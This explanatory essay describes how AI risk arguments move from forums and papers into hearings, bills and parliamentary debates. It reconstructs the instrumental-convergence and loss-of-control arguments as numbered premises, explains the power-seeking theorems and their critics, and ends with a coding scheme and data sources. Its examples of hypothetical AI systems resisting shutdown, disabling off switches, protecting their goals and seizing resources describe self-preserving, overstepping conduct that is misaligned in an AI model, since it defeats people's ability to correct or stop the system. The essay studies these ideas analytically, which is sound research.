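# Tracing AI risk arguments from research forums into legislatures

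## From research forum to legislature: the places and the documents

Tracing an AI risk argument means following it from the papers and web forums where researchers first made it to the hearings, speeches and bills where politicians use it. Warnings that a small circle of philosophers, programmers and forum writers discussed for years now appear in committee hearings in Washington, in the House of Lords and in a Californian statute. Lawmakers act on the version that reaches them, which may be shorter or bolder than the one researchers defended, or may be about something else.

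Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and gaining resources, because these help an agent achieve almost any goal.

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Legal definitions differ, including on whether people could ever regain control.

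The philosopher Nick Bostrom named instrumental convergence in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and credited the underlying idea to papers that the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro published in 2008. Loss of control has no such founding text. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues reviewed existing definitions in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (2025) and found no consensus. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), covers the risk that people will no longer be able to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" a model. This wording does not exclude cases where people could regain control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has a narrower definition, under which "regaining control is either extremely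 costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts that definition.

Instrumental convergence and loss of control are easy to confuse. Instrumental convergence is one explanation of why an AI system might resist correction, which could lead to loss of control. But people could also lose control through an ordinary malfunction, or because somebody instructed a system to escape oversight. A senator who warns of loss of control may therefore have no view on instrumental convergence.

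### Before the legislature

LessWrong, a web forum founded by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, has been a main hub for these arguments for more than a decade. Moderators read each newcomer's first contribution, and members vote posts up or down, with established members' votes counting for more. Some posts run past twenty pages, which leaves room for every premise and objection, and readers will notice if one is missing. Those readers also know the forum's vocabulary, including the "paperclip maximiser" (an imagined machine that turns everything it can reach into paperclips), so a post can omit much of the explanation a legislator would need.

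Academic papers and expert assessments add peer review, citations and stricter definitions, while still leaving room to qualify claims. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* spends several pages on loss of control and separately discusses what a system can do, whether it tends to use those abilities against people's intentions, and where people have deployed it. Its contributors found too little evidence to determine how today's capabilities and tendencies would scale into future risk.

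An open letter has to be acceptable to everyone who signs it, so fewer people will sign a detailed one. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American research and advocacy group, published a one-sentence statement signed by hundreds of scientists and executives. It ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war and gave no reasons.

Journalists then choose what to report for their own readers. In January 2026 the House of Lords debated superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and one peer briefly made the argument for instrumental convergence. Church Times' *Peers debate merits and dangers of super AI* (2026) opened instead with a bishop quoting Thomas Aquinas.

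Private briefings leave the least public evidence. A campaigner or a company's lobbyist may spend an hour with a legislator's staff, and the only public sign may be a word of thanks. Hansard (2026), the official record of the British Parliament, for example, shows Lord Hunt of Kings Heath thanking the campaign group ControlAI for "the support it is giving me" in the debate he opened on 8 January 2026. Other briefings are open to anyone. The House of Lords Library published one for peers before that debate. The question for the debate quoted the head of MI5, the domestic security service, on AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control".

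### A hearing in Congress

Witnesses at a congressional hearing normally give their evidence both in writing and orally. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), a Senate witness files a written statement, usually of any length, at least a day ahead and then summarizes it briefly at the hearing. Senators follow with questions, which committee staff have often drafted. Some committees limit each senator to five minutes per witness until every senator present has had a turn. House rules guarantee every committee member five minutes with each witness, including the time for answers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2015).

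A witness who makes the full argument is therefore most likely to make it in the written statement, but people quote the spoken exchange. *Washington is waking up to AGI*, an issue of the weekly AI policy newsletter Transformer, includes excerpts from a June 2025 House hearing on AI and China. Representative Jill Tokuda cited testimony from a witness, Mark Beall, and asked whether China or Russia "may lose control over their own advanced systems". She took the possibility as given, so any explanation of why a system would escape its makers' control had to come from the witness.

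A hearing creates a public record but does not itself change the law. Committees may print letters, research material and written answers to later questions alongside the transcript, so a paper can enter the record even if no one read any of it aloud.

### A bill and its parts

Lawyers employed by Congress turn a member's idea into statutory text. The House Office of the Legislative Counsel's *Introduction to Legislative Drafting* (2026) lists what they need to know first: whom the policy covers, who will administer it, what happens to people who ignore it, when it takes effect and how it fits with existing law. Some aims never become legislation because nobody can state the policy specifically enough. The claim that "advanced systems may seek power" gives drafters none of these details. A court could apply a rule such as "A developer shall report any attempt by its model to disable monitoring",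 which includes several of them but omits most of the original reasoning.

Members of Congress sometimes first publish a discussion draft, which the legal research group LawAI describes as a text meant to draw comments before a bill is formally introduced. Interest groups and government departments may also supply wording at any stage (Killion 2022, *Understanding Federal Legislation*). Once a member introduces the bill, it goes to committee. If both the House and the Senate pass it, it goes to the President. It becomes law if the President signs it, if ten days pass without a signature while Congress is in session, or if two thirds of each chamber vote to override a veto.

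Most bills never reach that point. The news outlet TribLive, using figures from the tracking site GovTrack, counted 14,273 measures introduced in the first fourteen and a half months of the Congress that began in January 2025. Congress had enacted 79 of them, about one in 180. Legis1 counted 101 laws by day 534 and noted that earlier Congresses nearly doubled their totals between that day and the end of their terms. If this Congress doubled its total and measures were introduced at the rate TribLive projected, fewer than one in a hundred would be enacted.

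Wording from a failed bill can reappear in a later draft, so someone who follows only bill numbers would miss the transfer. The law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists several earlier bipartisan bills whose provisions reappear in that large draft. One of them would write the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that evaluates AI systems, into statute.

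Within a bill, the place where a sentence stands determines what it can do.

**Findings** are the opening part of some bills, where the sponsors state the facts and opinions they offer as justification. Killion explains that findings generally have no legal effect of their own and cannot override the plain meaning of the provisions that follow. Courts sometimes consult them, though, to choose between two readings of a disputed provision or to judge whether Congress had the constitutional power to act. The House drafting office considers findings "generally unnecessary" and asks members who want them to bring their own draft. Findings are therefore the part of a bill where language from a member's office, or from whoever advised it, is most likely to survive nearly unchanged.

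**Definitions** have far more force, because a court will normally apply a term's statutory meaning even where ordinary usage differs. Killion's example is the Supreme Court's 2018 decision in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers*. An employee had reported suspected securities violations only to senior management and then sought protection from retaliation as a whistleblower. The statute defined a whistleblower as someone who gives information to the securities regulator, so he had no claim under it. A definition that begins with "means" covers only what it lists, while one that begins with "includes" can cover other cases. If a statute defined loss of control as any departure from an operator's rules, a trivial departure would count, whatever researchers had meant by the phrase. Disagreements over definitions and scope have also been a significant obstacle to legislation in the past, according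 to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS.

**Operative duties** are the provisions that require ("shall"), permit ("may") or forbid ("may not") something. A duty also needs a means of enforcement, or it may not change anyone's conduct. For example, a bill might contain a finding that AI systems might resist shutdown, a definition of loss of control and a duty to report it. Congress could delete the finding without changing any developer's obligations, but changing three words in the definition could double the number of reports.

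### European recitals and British debates

The European Union's counterpart to findings is the recital, a numbered paragraph before the articles of a law that gives reasons and creates no duties by itself. Unlike findings, these reasons are compulsory. The *Joint Practical Guide*, the drafting manual shared by the EU institutions, limits recitals to concise reasons for the main provisions and bars both binding rules and "political exhortations". Wishes and declarations don't belong in the articles either. For laws of general application, drafters need not recount the underlying facts, so an argument about AI may be reduced to a clause without its evidence. Still, the official explanatory notes to Britain's *European Union (Withdrawal) Act 2018* describe recitals as an aid to interpreting ambiguous legislation, though not as substantive provisions of law.

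In Britain, much of the discussion takes place in debates that cannot change the law. The UK Parliament's *Debates in Parliament* distinguishes substantive motions, which ask members to act or state an opinion and must end in a clear result, from neutral motions, which let them discuss a subject without deciding anything. The UK Parliament's *Westminster Hall debates* describes a common format in which MPs debate a neutral motion, without amendments or a vote in the room, and a minister replies. The Lords have a similar format, the question for short debate. Both give campaigners a statement in Hansard and a minister's answer.

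Speaking time is as limited as in Congress. In the January debate on a moratorium on superintelligent AI, peers had an advisory limit of four minutes each. Lord Tarassenko said that an intelligent speech on the subject in that time would take "a superhuman effort". Lord Strasburger covered surveillance, war, hacking, engineered pathogens and self-improving AI. He gave instrumental convergence a single sentence, saying that a system might learn that "gaining resources, influence and protection from shutdown" serves its long-term goals, and act accordingly.

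### A short timeline

Omohundro's papers of 2008 and Bostrom's of 2012 set out instrumental convergence in academic form, and LessWrong, which opened in 2009, gave the idea a regular audience. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The following spring, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and in May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified at a Senate hearing. Transformer treated the House hearing of June 2025 as a second and more durable wave of interest. Later that year California enacted Senate Bill 53, which lists loss of control among the incidents that developers must report, and Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a federal bill with its own definition of the term. The Lords held their two debates in January 2026. On 4 June, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*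 (2026) reported, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* places the release just after a White House executive order on AI security and the passage of a safety bill in Illinois. On 23 July the same two members introduced the core of the draft as the FRONTIER Act. A forum writer responded with *Congress moves at tech pace*, so by then forums were also reacting to legislation. The bill had not become law by early December 2026.

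### Four questions

When a phrase from the research literature appears in a bill or a speech, it raises four questions: whether the wording came from that literature, whether the reasoning came with it, who passed it on, and whether it changed the law. Each question needs its own evidence, because a yes to one doesn't answer the others.

Definitions can share wording but differ in meaning. The International AI Safety Report of 2025 and the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities from the same year, both define loss of control with the phrase "with no clear path to regaining control". Bengio is the first-named author of both, so a common source is more likely than borrowing between unconnected groups. A third 2025 text, the consensus statement from a meeting of AI experts in Shanghai, begins its definition almost as the report does but ends with a reference to "catastrophic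 and existential risks", as a side-by-side comparison by Stix and colleagues shows. The first two texts therefore define loss of control by whether people can recover it, while the Shanghai statement defines it by how bad the outcome would be.

Reasoning can also reach a legislature reworded and incomplete. Lord Strasburger's sentence shares little wording with Bostrom's, but it includes the central step, that resources and protection from shutdown are useful means. It omits the claim that they would be useful for a wide range of goals, which is what "convergence" means in "instrumental convergence". A search for copied phrases would miss the resemblance between the two sentences.

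Showing who carried an argument requires evidence about people. Lord Hunt's thanks show that ControlAI helped him, but not that it supplied any particular point in his speech, in which he also quoted the head of the AI company Anthropic and the British government's AI Security Institute. Representative Tokuda named her witness, Beall, which is stronger evidence, although it does not show where Beall found the argument.

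Legal change is the hardest of the four to show. It requires an enacted text and some reason to think that the text would have been different without the argument. California's statute is an enacted text, but the presence of "loss of control" in its list of incidents is weak evidence that the argument changed it. Legislators could have taken the term from a state advisory report, from the companies' own safety policies or from a researcher's testimony, and they could have wanted the reporting rule for reasons unrelated to machines seeking power.

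## Writing the original argument down premise by premise

To judge whether the reasoning behind a phrase reached a legislature, a researcher first has to write that reasoning down. This written version is called the source argument. It follows the argument as its original authors state it, set out as numbered premises, qualifiers and a conclusion. A qualifier is a word or clause that limits a claim, such as "tends to", "if" or a stated probability. Without a source argument for comparison, almost any worried remark about AI can seem to come from the research, and nobody can show what a speech left out.

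The source argument should also be listed with its author and date, because researchers have not all made the same case. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith notes that some writers think the argument has drifted, although he considers its basic thrust constant, and sets out his own version in six premises. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) includes a table that pairs those premises with reworded claims and warns that the two sets are not identical. A premise table for tracing extends that layout to more documents. It lists the source premises in rows and later documents in columns, and shows which premises each document states, implies, changes or omits.

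Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) put three popular objections into numbered form in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. They wanted plausible reconstructions and did not ask whether any particular critic held every premise. Tracing an argument requires a stricter standard, because a premise that no researcher wrote cannot have reached a legislature from research.

### Instrumental convergence, from Omohundro to Bostrom

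Omohundro posted *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) online shortly before it appeared in a 2008 conference volume. By drives he meant tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a ten-minute presentation, he built the argument around a chess-playing robot. He defined an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whatever the goal is. The robot can't play chess if someone switches it off, so it will act to stay on. It would also stop working towards chess if someone changed its goal, so it will protect that goal. Space, time, energy and matter help with almost any goal, so it will acquire them, with no built-in concern for the people it hurts. Omohundro allowed some exceptions. For example, a system might adopt a new desire for revenge, even at a loss to itself, because this would deter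 attackers.

Omohundro also argued that self-improving systems would come to maximize expected utility. Such a system gives each possible outcome a number, weights the numbers by probability and chooses the action with the highest average. A system that preferred Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis would waste resources going in circles, so it would have reason to fix its preferences. Bostrom was less sure, because an agent that never expects to meet anyone who could exploit such flaws may gain little by fixing them. The shared list below therefore omits this step.

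Bostrom put another premise first, the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. He presented this as a claim about what is possible, not as a forecast. He then named five means that would serve "a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations": survival, keeping one's final goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Each has limits. Survival is useful to an agent whose goal extends into the future. Gaining knowledge can take more effort than it is worth, and an agent with equally strong rivals, or without cheap technology, may not benefit from gathering more resources. He also disliked the word "drive", pointing out that people have no drive to file tax returns even though filing them helps with most other aims.

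Together the two authors supply six premises, labelled IC for instrumental convergence, with the qualifiers in italics:

- **IC1.** A *sufficiently* intelligent system chooses actions that advance its goals.
- **IC2.** *In principle*, *more or less* any level of intelligence can go with *more or less* any final goal.
- **IC3.** Staying in operation, keeping its goals and gaining abilities or resources would help an agent achieve *a wide range of* goals in *a wide range of* situations.
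- **IC4.** *Many* intelligent agents are therefore *likely* to pursue these means.
- **IC5.** The tendency will be present *unless* designers counteract it.
- **IC6.** *In many situations*, pursuing these means would harm human interests.

The conclusion is that a harmless-sounding goal is not enough to make a system harmless. IC2 is Bostrom's and IC5 is Omohundro's wording.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

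Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) expressed part of this argument mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They modelled the world as a finite set of states with moves between them. A goal is a reward function, which scores each state, and an optimal policy is a course of action that earns as much reward as possible. They asked which moves are optimal for most goals.

In a small example, a machine chooses whatever gives it the highest average score in the long run. It can shut down and stay off forever, or it can stay on and then settle permanently in a library, a workshop or a garden. The four destinations get the scores 10, 6, 3 and 0 in random order, and each order represents a different goal. In six of the 24 possible orders, "off" gets the 10 and the machine does best to shut down. In the other 18, or 75 percent, it does best to stay on. None of these goals includes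 survival. Staying on wins more often because three of the four destinations require it. With 99 rooms to choose from instead of three, staying on would be best for 99 percent of goals.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and they measure it by averaging the best achievable result over many goals. If each destination's score is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a single destination is worth 1/2 on average and the best of three is worth 3/4. In the example, shutting down therefore leaves the machine with a power of 1/2, and staying on gives it 3/4.

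The general proof takes any goal that makes shutdown best and swaps the score of "off" with the score of the library, which produces a goal that makes staying on best. Every goal that favours shutdown therefore has a partner that favours staying on, so staying on is best for at least half of the rearrangements of any goal. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli raised that guarantee to three quarters for the original paper's small example. They suggested that in the video game Pac-Man, perhaps only one goal in a million would favour dying at once.

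These results assume that the agent acts optimally and can observe the state it is in, that the number of states is finite, and that every rearrangement of the scores counts equally. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to hold more widely but have not proved it. They also conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others. A speaker who says mathematicians have proved that AI will seize power is presenting that conjecture as a proven result.

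The philosopher Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) proves related results without assuming that goals consist of rewards added up over time. Tarsney considers agents that maximize expected utility and have randomly drawn goals. If one of two branches contains every option in the other and more, such an agent is more likely than not to choose the larger. If the larger set extends the smaller in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it and would accept some risk to reach it. Survival roughly fits this pattern because, by doing nothing, a surviving agent could usually get the same outcome as if it had been destroyed. But real choices nearly always close some options while opening others, and many cannot be ranked by power unless one knows the agent's goals. Tarsney expects the results to be more useful for predicting the behavior of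 agents that have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

### Loss of control as a longer argument

The loss-of-control argument also depends on premises about who builds AI systems, how well the developers can train them, and whether anyone could correct a mistake.

The mathematician Irving John Good contributed the idea of runaway self-improvement in 1965. As Swoboda and colleagues summarize it, a system able to raise its own intelligence would get better at doing so with each round and might soon far surpass people. The computer scientist Stuart Russell stressed faulty objectives. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), by the philosopher David Thorstad, quotes an example in which people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as fast as possible, and it gives everyone tumours so that it can run trials. Russell also made the argument about shutdown with the example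 of a robot sent to fetch coffee, which it cannot do if it is dead. An article in Scientific American adds that the robot has a strong incentive to disable its own off switch.

Carlsmith's six premises connect these ideas to a catastrophe. In shortened form, with the label LC for loss of control, they are:

- **LC1.** *By 2070*, it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best people at *some* tasks that bring power, make plans and understand what power would let them do.
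- **LC2.** There are *strong* incentives to build and deploy them.
- **LC3.** It is *much harder* to build such systems so that they do not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but look attractive *at least superficially*.
- **LC4.** *Some* deployed systems seek power in unintended ways, with *high impact* (he suggests over a trillion dollars of damage in total).
- **LC5.** *Some* of this power-seeking grows until *nearly all* of humanity has permanently lost power.
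- **LC6.** That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Each premise after LC1 is conditional on the ones before it, so the probabilities multiply. If each premise had an 80 percent chance given the earlier ones, the chance that all of them hold would be about 26 percent. Carlsmith put the total at about 5 percent in 2021 and raised it to more than 10 percent in May 2022. A document that repeats LC5 without the conditions presents one possible outcome as a forecast.

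Carlsmith uses instrumental convergence to support LC3 and LC4. His version is narrower than Bostrom's because it covers only planning systems that already have problematic objectives. He argues that we should expect such systems to seek power in unintended ways "in general and by default", but he treats this as an empirical claim that could turn out false. Among other evidence, he cites an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI agents to play hide and seek. The agents learned to seize and lock blocks and ramps, although they earned points only for hiding or finding. This shows that agents can learn to gather resources without being directly rewarded for it, but the game was simple and its designers were not trying to prevent this behavior.

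Good's runaway self-improvement would make LC5 easier to reach, but Carlsmith gives it less weight than some earlier writers did, and a speech that leaves it out has not omitted one of his premises. He also does not require a single system to dominate the world. A legislator can worry about loss of control without accepting all six premises. Systems that resist correction, as in LC4, would be reason enough for some laws even if people eventually regained control.

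### Objections at the premise they attack

IC3 takes for granted what it means for something to help with a goal, and some critics question this. Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. If it just means making success more probable, it's easy to state the chess robot's reason for staying on, but that doesn't settle how much effort a given increase in probability would justify.

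Critics have objected more to the step from IC3 to IC4. Thorstad argues that an agent won't necessarily pursue something just because it would be useful. Money would serve many of his own goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. He adds that the argument for catastrophe requires agents to pursue enough power to disempower humanity permanently, which is a much stronger claim than that they will pursue some power. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept the general point, observing that states seek power without obliterating every competitor.

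Carlsmith had already answered a milder form of this objection. Most people don't try to found billion-dollar companies, because it takes great effort and is unlikely to succeed, but most would cross the street to collect a billion-dollar cheque. People have roughly equal abilities and face laws and social pressure, so their restraint may be a poor guide to how a system that could gain power easily would behave. This reply explains why power-seeking might increase with ability. It does not show that a system with some concern for people would sacrifice them, so Thorstad's distinction between a little power and catastrophic power still holds.

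The theorems face a different difficulty, because nobody picks an AI system's goals at random. Thorstad considers a person who would rather help an old woman across the street than rob her. One could swap the two values on paper, but that does not mean the person nearly became a robber. Suppose training the toy machine puts the top score on "off" nine times in ten and leaves the scores random otherwise. Staying on would then be best in only 7.5 percent of cases, even though it would still be best in 18 of the 24 possible orders.

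Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but reply that it may be hard to specify goals that do not encourage harmful power-seeking. Tarsney makes the related point that developers will find it hard to be very sure before deployment that they have removed a default tendency. He is undecided about how hard alignment, the task of giving systems the goals people intend, will prove. The dispute is therefore now about LC3 rather than the theorems.

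Thorstad also offers a counterexample called Dreamland, which replaces the single "off" state in the toy example with 99 harmless states, such as counting sheep. The machine can move among these states but can never leave them. Including the three rooms, there are now 102 destinations, and the top-scoring one is in Dreamland in 97 percent of cases. Most goals would therefore lead the machine to enter Dreamland. If that prediction is right, developers can easily fix the problem by adding such states. If a sensible machine would instead treat all the sheep-counting states as one, then counting states is a poor guide to whether it would avoid shutdown. Tarsney's comparison of nested options does not depend on such a count, but it covers fewer choices.

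In *Instrumental Convergence?*, a forum draft, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow raises a further challenge, accepting for the sake of argument that a carelessly designed system's desires resemble a random sample. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow finds that such an agent would still be biased towards leaving less to chance and, as Bostrom predicted, towards preserving its desires. According to Thorstad, Gallow also finds a tendency to keep options open, but argues that disempowering people might close options because it would leave fewer agents to interact with. These findings leave part of IC3 intact but weaken the inference from IC4 to IC6.

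Evidence from today's systems matters most for LC3. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, whether it would give people tumours to speed up cancer research. It refused and gave moral reasons. He concludes that systems with this much understanding are much less likely to take a badly worded goal literally. Carlsmith had argued earlier that understanding is not the main problem, because a system can know what people want without pursuing it. A refusal in a chat is weak evidence of what a system will pursue, and experiments in which language models act on a task test this more directly. Carlsmith also admits that training might teach systems never to consider plans for gaining power, even when their objectives are otherwise faulty. He thinks this would be delicate to achieve, but if it turned out to be easy, LC4 would lose much of its support.

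### Telling loss of control from its neighbours

In a speech, "loss of control" can refer to quite different problems. Swoboda and colleagues separate two main pathways to extinction, one through accidents and misuse and the other through AI systems with goals that conflict with human interests. Carlsmith makes a finer distinction between incompetence and misalignment. A trading system that tries to make money but misjudges a share price is incompetent. A misaligned system competently does something its designers did not want, like an employee who steals from the company rather than one who gives a bad presentation.

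His example of an AI system that runs an electricity grid can be extended to cover the main cases:

| Problem | What happens | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | An attacker orders the system to black out a city, and it obeys | The harmful aim is a person's |
| Ordinary malfunction | The system misreads a sensor and blacks out the city | The objective was right, but the system failed at it |
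| Misalignment without power-seeking | During storms the system supplies only one of two towns | The objective is faulty, but operators can still correct it |
| Loss of control through power-seeking | The system also breaks into other computers and blocks attempts to remove it | The system acts to prevent correction |
| Gradual disempowerment | Over the years the company closes its manual control rooms, until nobody can run the grid without the system | People give up control step by step, without resistance from the system |

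The source argument concerns misaligned power-seeking, although misuse or a malfunction can also lead to loss of control. Carlsmith limits the argument to disempowerment that AI systems impose on people, so a warning about growing dependence on AI is a different argument, even if the outcome is the same.

### The codebook

A codebook is a set of written rules that lets two people read the same document and fill in the premise table the same way. Each premise receives one of four codes.

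- **Stated:** the document asserts the premise in any wording, at about the original strength.
- **Implied:** the document does not assert the premise, but one of its own inferences fails without it. The coder must name that inference.
- **Changed:** the document makes a claim on the same point that is stronger, weaker or about something else. The coder writes down the difference.
- **Absent:** the document contains nothing on the point and no inference that depends on it.

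| Premise | Stated if the document asserts that | Changed if, for example, it asserts that |
|---|---|---|
| IC1 | the system chooses actions to advance a goal | the system acts from hatred or fear |
| IC2 | high intelligence does not guarantee good goals | intelligent systems will have bad goals |
| IC3 | the same means help with many different goals | one particular goal makes one means useful |
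| IC4 | many agents are likely to pursue those means | every agent will pursue them |
| IC5 | the tendency remains unless designers counteract it | no design could counteract it |
| IC6 | pursuing those means can harm human interests | it always leads to extinction |
| LC1 | skilled, planning systems that understand power will become feasible | computers will become more powerful |
| LC2 | developers have strong incentives to deploy them | only hostile states would deploy them |
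| LC3 | safe versions are much harder to build than ones that merely look attractive | safe versions are impossible |
| LC4 | some systems will seek power because of faulty objectives | criminals will direct systems to seize power |
| LC5 | humanity could permanently lose power as a result | one company could briefly lose control of a system |
| LC6 | that loss would destroy humanity's long-term potential | it would cause serious economic damage |

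Coders judge the document and ignore what they know of the speaker's other views. If a speaker describes a premise to reject it, coders mark it as stated and note the rejection. They record the conclusion separately, because a text can share a conclusion with the research while containing none of its premises, as the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction does. A second person codes the same document without seeing the first set of codes, and disagreements show which rules are too vague.

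In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro reduced his own argument to the claim that if your goal is to play good chess, and being turned off means playing none, you should try to avoid being turned off. This implies IC1, because the inference requires an agent that acts on its goal. It replaces the wide range in IC3 with a single goal and a single means, and changes IC4 from what many agents are likely to do to what one agent "should" do. It omits IC2, IC5 and IC6, including his own proviso about counteracting the tendency. A politician whose speech has the same gaps may have inherited them from a researcher's summary.

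## Gathering the texts and knowing what is missing

The choice of documents for a premise table can determine the result before coding begins. If a researcher collects forum posts from 2008 onwards but hearings only from 2023, every shared phrase will seem to have started on the forums. Both collections should therefore cover the same years. A third collection should hold other possible sources of the shared phrases, such as news reports, company safety policies and films. Films are serious candidates. At the June 2025 hearing where Beall testified, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi played a clip from *The Matrix* and described a rogue AI army that had "broken loose from human control" (transcript in U.S. House of Representatives, *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, 2025).

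### Forum posts and papers

LessWrong has a programming interface, which lets a program request posts and chosen fields, such as text, author, date and votes, instead of copying web pages. The EA Forum, the main discussion site of the effective altruism movement, runs on the same open-source software, so almost the same program works on both. Comments belong in the collection too, because objections and qualifiers missing from a post often first appear there. Vote totals include votes cast up to the day of the download, so a post that scores highly now may have been obscure when a bill's drafters could have read it.

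arXiv is a public archive where researchers post papers, often before peer review. It offers titles, abstracts and dates through its own interface and full texts in bulk, and it keeps earlier versions of each paper. But Omohundro and Bostrom published their founding papers elsewhere, as philosophers often do, so a collection drawn only from arXiv would lack the start of the argument.

Existing datasets save much of this work. Jan Kirchner and colleagues released one in 2022 that combines forum posts with papers on AI alignment, and volunteers maintain a later one called the Alignment Research Dataset. Both can help find the source of a phrase, but because their compilers picked texts for relevance to alignment, neither can show how common an argument was among AI researchers in general.

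### Bills, hearings and debates

Bills in Congress are well documented. GovInfo, the federal government's document service, offers every published version since 1993, with bulk downloads, according to its guide *Congressional Bills*. Congress.gov adds summaries, amendments and a list of each bill's steps. Neither site reliably has discussion drafts, which have no bill number. Anyone comparing the June 2026 draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act with the FRONTIER Act should save the draft from its sponsors' websites in case it is taken down.

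Hearing records are less complete. Most hearings appear on GovInfo between two months and two years after they take place, according to its *Congressional Hearings* page, and some never appear because the committee decides what to release. The plain-text files also omit scanned pages that the PDFs include, so a program that downloads only text may miss a witness's written statement. Many committees post testimony soon after a hearing, but the published volume adds the questions and answers, as the U.S. Senate's *How to . . . find committee hearings* explains. For unpublished hearings, the Library of Congress (2015) recommends C-SPAN recordings, committee video and the House's document repository. A researcher can transcribe the video and mark the transcript as unofficial.

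The Congressional Record includes floor speeches from both chambers. *Using the Congressional Record* describes it as "substantially verbatim", with technical and grammatical corrections allowed. Members can also insert material they never spoke. The Senate marks these insertions with a bullet, which coders should keep because nobody in the chamber heard the words.

Hansard's editors remove repetition and correct obvious slips, so small differences from a speaker's script mean little. EUR-Lex, the European Union's legal database, holds the Commission's proposals and the final laws in the official languages, but much of the bargaining between proposal and law takes place in closed meetings. American states publish their own bills, and services such as LegiScan and Open States collect them. Many state committees publish video without a transcript, so it is usually easier to trace wording between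 state bills than to find who argued for it.

### AGORA and the missing findings

The Emerging Technology Observatory, part of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), maintains the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA), a collection of laws, bills, standards and similar documents about AI. The Observatory's *Documentation* says AGORA aims to cover all federal laws and regulations on AI since 2020, whether enacted or only proposed. Staff still collect state and foreign documents as they come across them, so a count by country would mostly measure their collecting effort.

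AGORA has a more serious gap for anyone tracing arguments. *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*, by Arnold, Schiff and colleagues, explains that screeners leave out a document that mentions AI only in its findings or in other text without practical effect. Annotators then tag the remaining documents based only on their operative text. A researcher's language is most likely to survive in the findings, so these rules filter out some of the best evidence. The dataset partly compensates by splitting most documents into segments and flagging those without legal effect. Someone tracing an argument can search the flagged segments and then check GovInfo for bills that AGORA excluded.

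The tags also vary in reliability. Arnold and colleagues measured how far two separate pairs of annotators agreed, beyond chance, when labelling the same 21 documents. The overall score was 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement, but the weakest tag scored only 0.43. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), its entry for the bill that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced that year, labels the bill as applying primarily to government. But section 4 would make developers join a federal testing program, with fines of at least $1 million a day for refusing. A second editor had not yet checked the entry.

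### Units, dates, versions and duplicates

The best unit of text depends on the question. Sentences suit a search for copied wording. A premise table needs whole statements, because a witness may give a premise in one paragraph and the conclusion three paragraphs later. Bills divide naturally into sections, but sections depend on each other. Section 5 of the Hawley–Blumenthal bill orders tests for "adverse AI incidents", and only the definitions in section 3 show that these include loss of control. AGORA's annotators tag each segment without considering definitions elsewhere in the document, so their tags can miss the link. Storing the smallest unit with a reference to the larger text around it is safest.

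Each unit also needs more than one date. A bill has a drafting date, which usually stays private, and an introduction date. A hearing has the date it took place, the date its transcript came out and the date GovInfo stored the file. Confusing these dates can reverse the apparent direction of influence. On 25 June 2025, Beall urged Congress to create a "classified test and evaluation program" for measuring the risks of loss of control and weaponization. On 29 September, the two senators introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), a bill for classified testing that covers both risks. If the official hearing volume came out in 2027 and a researcher sorted by publication date, Beall would seem to be repeating the bill. The right order makes influence possible but does not establish it, since Beall and the senators could both have drawn on an earlier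 proposal.

A forum post's record should include the dates it was first posted and last edited. For papers, the date of the first public version matters more than the journal date.

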